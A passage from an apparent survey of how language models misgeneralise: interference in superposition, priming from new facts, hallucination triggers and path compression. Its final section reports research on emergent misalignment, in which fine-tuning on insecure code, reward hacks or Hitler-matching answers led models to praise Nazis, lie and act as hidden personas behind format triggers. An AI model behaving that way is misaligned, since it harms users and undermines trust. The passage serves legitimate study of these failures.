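One active feature is recovered exactly because the ReLU removes the interference. Two active features weaken each other, and three cancel out. If each feature is independently active with probability *p*, the average error is 1.5p²(1 + p). The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and always output the average value *p* for the third, with an error of p(1 − p). The errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.05, sharing makes the error about twelve times smaller (0.004 against 0.048), while at p = 0.5 it makes the error more than twice as large (0.56 against 0.25). A third dimension would remove the error.

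Interference can also make an absent feature appear active. Suppose five features are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only the two on either side of the first feature are active. The sum of their vectors points exactly along the first feature's direction. The dot product of this sum with each feature's direction is 0.62 for the absent first feature, but only 0.19 for each of the two active ones. A bias of -0.31, enough to filter out the overlap between two neighbouring features, would leave only the absent feature visible. Elhage and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that this kind of interference contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

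Such an association is spurious, even though nothing in the training data suggested it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that a network can reduce the harm by overlapping features that rarely occur together. But which features rarely occur together depends on the training data. If later inputs combine those features more often, interference that was too rare to matter during training may begin to matter.

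Some overlap is useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of a fairly small set of features with human ratings and finds evidence that language models use the angles between features to encode how concepts are related. Overlap between two directions is therefore not necessarily a side effect of compression.

### Interference in trained language models

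Nobody has a list of a trained model's true features to check the recovered ones against. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) avoid most of this difficulty by studying connections between words, whose identity is known. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). It passes all information through 256 dimensions. They multiply the matrices along each path through the model to calculate the strength of the direct connection from every input token to every output token, and do the same for connections that involve attention or internal features. This gives about 331 million connections, which training cannot set independently because they all share the 2.9 million parameters.

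For example, in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model still gets the word right because its other paths give "utions" low scores. The direct path favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the remaining main path favours "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total score.

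Turner and colleagues score each connection by how much it changes the model's output and by how much the loss rises when they ablate it. Harmful connections have only moderate effects, and in each part of the model the most effective helpful connection has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. The loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Among connections with moderate effects, however, the size of the effect does not distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones.

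These removals took place in the expanded version of the model. Each connection is a product of shared matrices, so no edit to the original parameters can delete one without disturbing others, even when a developer knows the connection is useless, as with the link from "IN" to "utions".

The test for harm would also miss spurious associations like the link from Paris to Java. It measures loss on the training data, where that link lowers the loss whenever the text mentions a person's language, so the link would count as helpful. The method can find errors caused by compression, which the training data contradict or do not require, but it cannot find rules that are true of the training data and false in the world.

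It is uncertain how far the findings extend to large models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the phenomenon in an even simpler network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger language model, researchers at Anthropic found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens, but they did not measure whether those connections did any harm. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in large language models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this analysis covers the final layer, which scores the tokens, but not the layers in between. It adds that typical interference can be small when few features are active at once, even if their directions overlap.

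### The claim that interference is inescapable

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, argue that any memory organised by meaning must forget and must sometimes recall things that it never stored. Their proofs rest on several assumptions:

- the memory retrieves items by a score that rises with the product of two vectors
- only the meaning of an item helps with retrieval
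- the representation is the best one possible within a limited information budget
- the space of meanings has a finite number of dimensions locally, so some share of all possible items lies close to any stored item
- for false recall, the vector of the item that was never stored lies close to a weighted average of the stored ones.

Under the theorem on forgetting, the probability of still retrieving an item is exp(−μΛ), where μ is the share of the space close enough to compete with the item, and Λ is the expected number of items added since. If μ is one in a thousand, the probability falls to 37% after 1,000 additions and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. The formula gives the probability that no competitor has arrived, so it assumes that one close competitor is enough to lose the item. It also assumes that μ stays fixed as the memory grows. A system that sharpened its representation of a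 crowded region could forget less than the formula predicts, for as long as its budget allowed.

The argument about false recall is simpler. In the psychological test, people study a list of related words, such as words to do with sleeping, and later claim to have seen "sleep", which was not on the list. If the vector for "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors on the list, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. If the listed words score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 and count equally, "sleep" scores 0.90, so any threshold that accepts all three also accepts "sleep". This also holds when the average is only approximate, if the discrepancy is smaller than the margin by which the listed words pass the threshold.

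Barman and colleagues ran this test with 24 published word lists. They used a vector database, which stores texts as vectors and retrieves the nearest ones. With the threshold set so that it accepted no unrelated words, the database accepted 58% of the related words that were not on the lists. People accept about 55% of such words. A seven-billion-parameter language model accepted none, because it could check the list in its prompt. A keyword search also accepted none, but it agreed with retrieval by meaning on only 15.5% of queries.

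The paper's subtitle refers to every semantic memory system, but the theorem exempts systems that keep an exact record of what they stored or use an outside program to verify it. Barman and colleagues regard these as workarounds, but the exemption makes a large practical difference because many deployed systems could keep such a record. The paper is a preprint. Its authors declare a financial interest in a company, and they tuned one parameter of the forgetting experiments to match their own earlier result.

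For factual knowledge stored in a model's weights, they report that the same language model answered all questions correctly when fewer than 50 sentences in a Wikipedia sample were close in meaning to the question, and 11% when more than 1,000 were. They interpret the decline as interference. But the questions may also have differed in other ways, such as how well known the answers are, and the comparison does not rule out those differences as the cause.

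"Sleep" is related to the words on the list, so the association is a sound generalisation, but it is the wrong answer to a question about which words were seen. The theorem therefore concerns how hard it is to separate generalisation from an exact record using a single similarity score. It does not show that true generalisations cannot be separated from false ones.

### More width

The number of nearly perpendicular directions available to a network grows exponentially with its width. The squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions is on average 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* finds that, under strong superposition, the loss from imperfect representation also falls as 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is, and measurements on language models agree with this. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds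 that small toy models leave out some features entirely, even when all are equally important, and that the number they represent grows with width until all are included.

Barman and colleagues argue that width does not help, because the part of a representation that carries meaning uses few dimensions however many are available. By one measure, their language model's internal vectors varied along only about 18 of 3,584 dimensions. Their direct test is weaker evidence. They padded vectors of 1,024 numbers with zeros up to 4,096 and concluded that forgetting stayed the same, but their results table gives a forgetting exponent of 0.83 before padding and 0.31 after. Padding with zeros also gives a network no new directions to use, so the test has little bearing on training a wider network.

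The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of overlap. Increasing width reduces accidental overlap between unrelated features, such as the overlap that links "IN" and "utions". It does not push related items apart when their closeness lowers the loss. Alice and Raul are such a pair. Huang and colleagues' theorem predicts the Java inference even when every name has its own column.

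### Separate memories and context

Another response is to store specific details and general patterns separately. According to the complementary learning systems hypothesis, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns general structure. Barman and colleagues think that even this arrangement manages the trade-off without removing it. A comparable AI system would combine a language model with a database of exact records. If the database records that Raul codes in Python, the system can look this up without confusing him with Alice. If it has no entry for Raul, the model can still wrongly infer from his city that he codes in Java. Instructing the model to answer only from the database would prevent that error, but it would also prevent the correct inference that he speaks French.

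Context can also resolve interference that remains in the weights, as with ACETYLCHOLINE, where the other paths outweighed the bad connection. This has limits too. In Barman and colleagues' experiments, the language model retrieved facts from its prompt almost perfectly when the prompt contained fewer than 100 similar facts, and almost never when it contained more than 200. Nurisso and colleagues saw no such collapse in their birth-year task, but the task included at most 100 people.

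A network could use the question itself as context, comparing people by city when the question is about the language they speak and by employer when it is about programming. This would avoid the single fixed distance that both theories assume. But the network would have to learn which property matters for which question, and in the Java training set the city predicts the programming language perfectly.

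### Disentangled representations are not enough

If a network had a disentangled representation of people, later layers could at least read city, employer and programming language without interference between them. *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether disentanglement leads to compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network receives a horizontal and a vertical position and has to draw a blurred spot at that point. Separate units encode the two positions, so the inputs are already disentangled. The training data leave out all spots in a central square but include every horizontal and vertical position in other combinations.

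The network failed on the central square. It often drew several spots, or put the spot in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues found that, for a new pair of positions, its output was approximately a sum of training images, some with the right horizontal position and some with the right vertical one. In effect, it treated an image as relevant if either coordinate matched, although the task requires both to match. The network received the two coordinates separately, but measurements of successive layers showed that it mixed them again. The same kind of failure occurred with several ways of encoding the positions and with a second network design.

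Networks did learn to combine the positions when Liang and colleagues made them keep the two factors separate in the output image, either by changing the architecture and adding a training penalty or by choosing training images that encouraged the separation. To do this, they had to know what the factors were and how they combine in a picture. This is obvious for a drawing of a spot, but for the attributes of people in ordinary text, a developer would first have to decide which should vary independently and which, like city and spoken language, should not.

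## Experiments: teaching language models new facts

Researchers fine-tune full-sized language models on invented facts, then ask them about something the fine-tuning text left out. This tests whether the models extend true and false rules alike, as the small models in the proofs do.

### Five rules about invented people

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models of seven to nine billion parameters on sentences about 100 people with invented names, divided into five groups of 20. The members of each group shared a fact, such as being born in Brazil, and an implication, such as coding in Assembly. The training text included the fact for all 20 members but the implication for only four. They then tested the models on the implication for the other 16.

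They repeated this with five rules. One linked cities to their real languages. Another used the same cities and languages but paired them wrongly, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to music.

For each question, Huang and colleagues sorted ten candidates (the five facts and the five implications) by the probability the model gave them. They recorded the position of the answer that follows from the rule, counting from 0. The table gives the mean position over three runs, so lower numbers mean stronger inferences.

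| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that ranked all ten candidates at random would average 4.5, but this baseline is too easy to beat because the models had already learned in earlier training that "codes in" is followed by a programming language, not a country. That alone would put the five programming languages first, in random order, for an average of 2.0. Against the 2.0 baseline, three of the twenty scores for fictitious rules show no learning, and two more (1.64 and 1.84) show little. Qwen's 4.55 has a standard error of 2.33,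 so its three runs must have differed widely.

Half of the twenty scores are below 1, and the lowest are strong evidence. Positions count from 0, so any answer that misses first place has a position of at least 1. A mean position of 0.19 therefore implies that the rule's answer came first at least 81% of the time, while a mean of 0.93 implies only that it came first at least 7% of the time.

The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates (the size of the training steps) for each model and rule and reported the result from the one that did best on the test questions. They note that the inference is sensitive to this setting. The table therefore shows that models can extend a false rule from four examples per group, but not how often they would do so at a learning rate that a developer chose for other reasons.

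A further test used 500 real names from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. Huang and colleagues invented links between ten birthplaces and ten sports and stated the sport for half of the people. Counting from 0, the sport linked to a person's birthplace ranked between 0.68 (Gemma) and 3.30 (Qwen) on average. Random order would give 4.5, so all five models' averages were better than chance, though Llama's average of 2.29 had a standard error of 4.26.

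### What earlier training contributes

The first two columns of the table differ only in which language goes with which city, and every model did better with the real pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real pairs are easier to learn because they match what the models had already learned. With the real pairs, a model hardly needs the four examples, because once it has stored that Raul lives in Paris, the link it already had from Paris to French is enough to give the answer. Fine-tuning on the cities without the languages would show how much the examples add.

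With the wrong pairs, the old link competes with the new one. A model that still put the real language first and ranked the other four at random would average 2.5. Mistral's average of 2.10 could come from a mixture of the old link and the new one, or from guessing.

This complicates the claim that one mechanism produces both kinds of inference. The nuclear-norm theorem leaves out earlier training and applies equally to both rules. In the five language models, earlier training partly separated the true link from its false counterpart. It helped less with rules that ordinary text neither supports nor contradicts. OLMo scored 0.15 for country and programming language, nearly as good as its 0.07 for the real languages (lower is better).

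### Is the inference a hallucination?

Huang and colleagues call the fictitious inferences hallucinations, but the rules have no exceptions in the training data. If people chose among five programming languages independently and at random, the chance that the four members whose language is stated would agree within each of the five groups is about one in 30 billion. A statistician who knew nothing else about these 100 people would conclude that Raul probably codes in the same language as the rest of his group. The scoring also counts this conclusion as correct.

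Making the inference about a real programmer from Brazil would be a mistake, but the test covered only people named in the training text. The mistake could also be in how confident the model is, which a ranking doesn't measure. A model that barely favoured Assembly, giving it a probability of 22% and the other four languages 19.5% each, would still get a perfect score of 0.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models extend a rule from a few examples whether or not a causal link underlies it. It is weaker evidence that they then say false things, because showing that requires questions whose right answers are already known and which the new text gives no reason to answer differently.

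### A new word turns up in the wrong places

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studies questions of this kind using Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts, nearly all written by the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text leads up to one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword has 110 texts of eleven kinds, ranging from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words.

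The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, in a separate run for each. For 20 to 40 consecutive steps, the text took one of the eight places in the batch, while ordinary training material filled the rest. They then calculated two ratios:

memorisation score = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

priming score = average over test openings of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)

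Priming is a rise in the probability of a newly learned word in contexts where it does not belong. The test openings share the keyword's theme but are unrelated to the text.

One text begins with hurricanes and ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, Google's language model PaLM 2 began to suggest vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. For some prompts, vermilion replaced an answer that had been highly probable, such as grey for sand. Nothing in the text supports these answers, so they are clearer cases of misgeneralisation than the Assembly inference.

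The priming score measures relative change, so it can be high even when the keyword remains unlikely. If the probability of "vermilion" after an opening rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never produce the word. When Sun and colleagues let the model write freely, higher scores went with more frequent use of the keyword.

### Surprising words spread more

Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of the texts as predictors of priming, including length, readability and the model's overall loss on the text. The best predictor was the probability that the model, before training, gave the keyword in the context of the text. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in two sizes of PaLM 2, in FLAN (a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions),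 in Gemma 2B and in Llama 7B.

All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test openings, so the word starts from the same probability each time. The more surprising texts still caused more priming, so the pattern does not arise simply because rare words have more room to rise in probability.

Three appearances of a text, one every 20 training steps, were enough to produce the relationship between surprise and priming. The relationship also held with gaps of 50 steps. When the model trained on two texts from different themes at the same time, each text primed about as much as it did alone. The relationship was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put a text in the prompt instead of training on it.

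Training on a text about vermilion raised the probability of the word "vermilion" far less after openings about countries or jobs than after openings about colours, although some effect remained. This suggests that training changed how the model chooses a colour more than how it chooses words in general. A model would need the same kind of transfer between questions about colour to make good use of a new fact about colours.

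Sun and colleagues say they still do not know the mechanism that links surprise to priming. An obvious explanation is that the model has to change more to learn an unlikely word, since raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to near certainty takes a bigger change than raising it from 1 in 10. If so, priming should grow along with memorisation. Over the first five training steps, the two grew together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They were also less closely coupled in FLAN, which has the same architecture as PaLM 2, so the coupling seems to depend on how a model was trained as well as on its design.

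### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy, a "stepping-stone" rewrite, puts related words before the surprising keyword in the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, the claim that a ripe banana is vermilion becomes a claim that it is not the usual yellow but a bright red-orange, more accurately called vermilion. Sun and colleagues rewrote the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

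Because these 48 texts had the highest scores, some decline was likely on a second try. But simply rewording the texts reduced priming by less, as did adding sentences about the consequences of the claim, so the stepping stones probably account for some of the decline. They may also move the problem to another word. The score tracks only the keyword, so it would not detect the problem if the model now said that polluted water is red-orange. Sun and colleagues leave synonyms and related terms to future work.

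The second remedy changes the update itself. After training, Sun and colleagues reset the 8% of weights that had changed most to their earlier values and kept the other changes. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96% and left memorisation largely intact. Resetting only 4% had little effect. Resetting 8% cut priming by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama.

Sun and colleagues found this by accident. Earlier work had shown that the largest changes are often enough to preserve what a model learns in fine-tuning. Keeping only the largest 15% did preserve memorisation, but it also preserved priming. Keeping only the next-largest 15% reduced priming. They do not know why, though they see a possible connection to methods for protecting private training data that limit the size of each update.

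One possibility is that the model stores the memorised text redundantly, across large and small changes, while priming depends mainly on the large ones, so that the two are partly separate in the weights. A simpler possibility is that removing the largest changes weakens the whole update, and that the text was memorised more strongly than recall requires. Suppose training puts the keyword's logit 8 points ahead of its rivals in its own text, and raises it by 4 points after an unrelated opening where the keyword had been very unlikely. Halving both numbers lowers the keyword's probability in its own text from 99.97% to 98.2%, but lowers the priming score from about 55 to about 7. Priming falls by 86% and recall hardly changes, even without separate storage. Shrinking all the changes by a common factor and comparing the result with the selective method would help distinguish the two explanations.

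### Wanted inferences from the new text

Suppose a model learns from a new document that a delivery company has painted all its vans vermilion. A good update would let it infer the colour of the company's van outside a customer's door without changing its predictions about the colour of sand. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model could still complete the sentence it had trained on when each remedy was applied. For the second remedy, they also checked that the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. A model could pass both tests and still be unable to infer the van's colour.

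A result from Sun and colleagues gives some reason to suspect such a loss. They report that priming correlates with two measures adapted from research on editing models. Both measure how much more readily a model produces a text's keyword after training on a reworded or rearranged version of that text. This transfer between wordings is usually desirable. If texts that cause more of it also cause more priming, a method that suppresses priming may suppress some of the useful transfer too. The correlation comes from ordinary training, so it does not show whether the remedies have this effect.

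Huang and colleagues' design could provide the missing test. A researcher could train a model on the rules for French and for Java, undo the largest 8% of the weight changes, and count how many French and Java answers remain. Both kinds might well disappear, since the size of a weight change offers no obvious way to distinguish a true rule from a false one. In their present form, both remedies treat all spread of the new word alike, so they may suit a developer who wants a model only to store a fact.

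### Answers drawn from an irrelevant sentence

Other researchers start from errors in trained models and look for the steps that produce them. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence in front of a question. Llama 3 correctly names French as the original language of the film "A Secret", but names Japanese when the question follows a sentence about the Honda Civic. They describe this as class-based misgeneralisation. The question determines the class of the answer (a language), and the model combines that class with a feature of the wrong subject (Honda's country) to produce "Japanese".

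The experiment used 106 million prompts, each combining an irrelevant sentence with a factual question. The questions were of 39 types. The added sentence lowered Llama 3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. Accuracy changed much less than the answers did because many of the original answers were already wrong, and an irrelevant sentence can sometimes lead to a right answer by luck. In a sample of 500 new answers that the added sentence had brought into the model's top three, 71% belonged to the right class and used a recognisable feature of the sentence. The added sentence determined the top answer almost as often in the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (about 24% of cases) as in the one with eight billion (about 25%).

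Some of the evidence about internal steps is only observational. When Cheng and colleagues translated each layer's activations into words, class words such as "languages" appeared in earlier layers than specific answers such as "Japanese". This is consistent with their account but does not show that the model uses the class to find the answer.

They also added noise to the words of the irrelevant sentence or the question, then restored the clean activations one place at a time to see where the original answer recovered. Information from the question began to have an effect at about layer 8, while information from the added sentence reached the end of the prompt from about layer 17. Next, in 1,000 prompts where the added sentence had determined the answer, they blocked attention to that sentence in layers 17 and 24 only. In 465 cases the answer switched to one based on the question. The probability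 of the sentence-based answer fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they blocked two random layers.

The opposite intervention, blocking attention to the question, was less specific. It changed 225 of 1,000 answers that the question had determined and lowered their probability by 8.4 points, compared with 5.7 points when attention was blocked at random layers.

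In this experiment, right and wrong answers arrive by partly separate routes in a full-sized model. The routes differ in where the information comes from, not in whether it is relevant. If the preceding sentence had said that "A Secret" was a Japanese production, the later route would presumably have carried the information the model needed. Blocking that route helps only when someone already knows that the sentence is irrelevant. The errors also come from the prompt, so the result does not show that facts learned in training would divide in the same way.

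### Evidence that fails to determine the answer

A model can also ignore a sentence that it should use. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, ask why a model can follow a rule given in its prompt but contradict evidence given in the same way. They use "out-of-context hallucination" to mean an answer that is unfaithful to the evidence in the prompt, which is largely unrelated to the out-of-context reasoning that links Paris to Java.

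Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify, from the activations alone, whether a sentence was serving as an instruction, as evidence or as a distraction. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they replaced the rule or the evidence in a prompt with a different one, then added to the activations the difference that the original would have made. This restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence, averaged over three models. Adding a difference from the wrong role restored it in only 15% of cases for rules and 21% for evidence.

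They conclude that following a rule and ignoring evidence involve a common mechanism but differ in how strongly the relevant part of the prompt influences particular words of the answer. They report that a wrong choice can be reversed when this influence becomes large enough. A model may therefore have the evidence in its activations but contradict it because it gives it too little weight. Deleting an association would not necessarily correct this kind of error.

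### Triggers in the input

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, connect false answers to the training text. They propose that certain combinations of words in the input, not necessarily adjacent, trigger these answers. In one example, when the input mentions a successful singer who never watched "The Lion King", the model OLMo becomes more likely to identify him as Elton John, who composed songs for the film.

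They define the association between a trigger and an output as the logarithm of the factor by which the trigger raises the output's probability. If the triggers act independently, their associations add up:

log P(output | input) = log P(output) + sum of the associations

A false answer is more likely than the right one when its sum is larger. If two names are equally common, and their associations add up to 5 for the wrong name and 4 for the right one, the wrong name is about 2.7 times as likely. True and false associations are added in the same way. For example, the link from "The Lion King" to Elton John gives the right answer when someone asks who composed the songs.

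To find the trigger for a given error, Sun, Gai and colleagues repeatedly replace random parts of the input with similar words and look for the combination that best predicts the error. They then test the trigger by surrounding it with new text, some of it random. With half of the original input kept, the false output recurred in 46.5% of trials with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% with OLMo, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% for the best rival method of finding triggers. In one example, fragments of a link to a scientific paper made GPT-4o describe a different and much more famous paper, even when the surrounding text was meaningless.

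All these interventions change the input, so they show that a few words can cause the error, but not where the model stores the association. The paper also proves that a transformer can represent many word combinations in nearly perpendicular directions, but the proof does not show that trained models do this.

The researchers searched about 400 million documents from OLMo's training corpus and counted how often each false output occurred in documents that contained its trigger. This frequency correlated with how reliably the trigger produced the error in OLMo (0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). This would be expected if the model had learned a real regularity of its training text and applied it in the wrong place, but proving that the documents caused the errors would require retraining the model without them.

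### True steps that merge into a false one

A model can form a false link by combining true ones. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on paths through artificial networks of people. They had created the networks, so they could check every step of an answer. They could also vary the amount of data, the length of training and the design of the model.

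In one experiment, the prompt listed some of the connections in a ten-person network, and the model had to find a path using only those. Early in training, models often used connections that existed in the full network but were missing from the list, an error Dai and colleagues call path reuse. Models trained on 20% of the available examples eventually learned to use only the listed connections, but models trained on 0.1% did not, however long they were trained.

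Path compression appeared later in training. The network now had 1,000 people in separate communities, and the model had to find a path from memory. Accuracy came close to perfect and then declined as training continued, from 0.97 to 0.85 in a network with 50 communities and from 1.0 to 0.98 in one with 10. The model had begun to skip people, so that if David knew John and John knew Kim, it would go straight from David to Kim. Each step on the charts represents seven passes over the data, so the decline occurred under heavy repetition. It also occurred in deeper models and in two other designs.

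Dai and colleagues suggest that the model confuses the next person on a path with people who tend to appear a little later. In an invented example, David has five friends, each equally likely to come next, and all five lead to Kim. If the model gives a weight of 0.7 to the next step and 0.3 to the one after, each friend gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while Kim gets 0.30. The model then predicts Kim, although no path goes directly from David to her.

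They call this a hypothesis. It is supported by their finding that the false steps increasingly led to people with many connections as training went on, but they did not test it by changing one person's connections while holding the rest of the network fixed. If the hypothesis is right, the false step comes from a correct observation that Kim often appears soon after David. The same observation could help a model that had to guess who David might meet through friends.

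The effect also appeared in models trained on prose. Dai and colleagues had a language model turn paths through a network of 500 people into short stories, then trained new models on the stories. These models skipped the fewest people early in training. They skipped more later, and the number did not fall back to its early low even after the loss had settled, so ordinary measures of training progress would not have revealed the problem.

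Further training could repair some of the damage. Dai and colleagues took models at three stages, with accuracies of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.68, and fine-tuned them in two ways. Training on more example paths raised accuracy by at most about 0.2, and sometimes made the most damaged model worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for steps that exist in the network, raised accuracy by up to about 0.3 and was more stable. But the researchers had to know every true connection to give that reward, and a developer who trains on ordinary text does not have this information.

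## Experiments: how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread

The priming that Sun and colleagues measured puts one word into contexts where it does not belong. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in conversations about almost anything. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment.

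The training data fit at least two rules: the model writes insecure code when a user asks for code, or it harms the user whatever the request. This is another case of the identification problem. Gradient descent often arrives at something closer to the second rule.

### Insecure code and two controls

The fine-tuning set contains about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw. The user has not asked for a flaw, and the assistant does not mention it. Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence.

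After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing which answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer figure. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code.

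The original experiment had two controls. In one, the user requests were the same but the assistant's code was secure. The model did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code alone was not the cause. The other control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This did not make the model broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material explains why the assistant would write insecure code without malice, whereas unrequested flaws imply a malicious assistant.

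Some of the same researchers later found a problem with the teaching control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the control's data and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With that note, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o showed only a slight effect (0.3%). The harmful behaviour in GPT-4.1 had therefore become tied to the teaching context. The control's result also did not reproduce in a smaller model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the plain insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on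 the teaching version.

Many models do not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. They then asked the models to complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models were consistently more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in one of two runs. Misalignment increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), though a few very large models account for much of that trend.

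The type of training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. The test includes sentences about human safety, so medical advice is closer to it than code is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a fine-tuned model's raw score mixes behaviour the model already had, generalisation within the training subject, and spread beyond that subject. Only spread beyond the subject is emergent misalignment, and the medical figure probably includes some generalisation within it.

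### Other narrow data with broad effects

Narrow data can also change a model broadly without making it harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and it began to act as though it belonged to that century on other topics too. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites this as evidence that the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning extend beyond misalignment.

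The same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, including Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the training set also included 3,000 ordinary examples. Afterwards, the model often gave its name as Hitler and was broadly misaligned when asked to use the unusual format, but otherwise behaved normally. Inferring Hitler from the 90 answers is sound, since few other people fit them all. The same ability to combine scattered facts produces the correct answer about Raul's French.

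Reward hacking has similar effects. A model hacks a reward when it scores highly in training without doing the intended task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in *School of Reward Hacks* that training on hacks of harmless tasks can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses to train its models. This is more realistic than the insecure-code experiment because the model learns from its own attempts at real training tasks instead of copying answers that researchers chose. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment remained in some contexts after the model was trained further on human feedback.

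Good behaviour spreads as well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning for truthfulness improved accuracy outside the training subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that fine-tuning misaligned models on good answers brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, regardless of which task had caused it or which task the good answers came from. A developer who prevented fine-tuning from changing any behaviour outside the training task would also prevent this kind of repair.

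Experiments on repairing misalignment need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training on a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment and protect the model against further bad training, but the protection depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

### Why a narrow change is harder to learn

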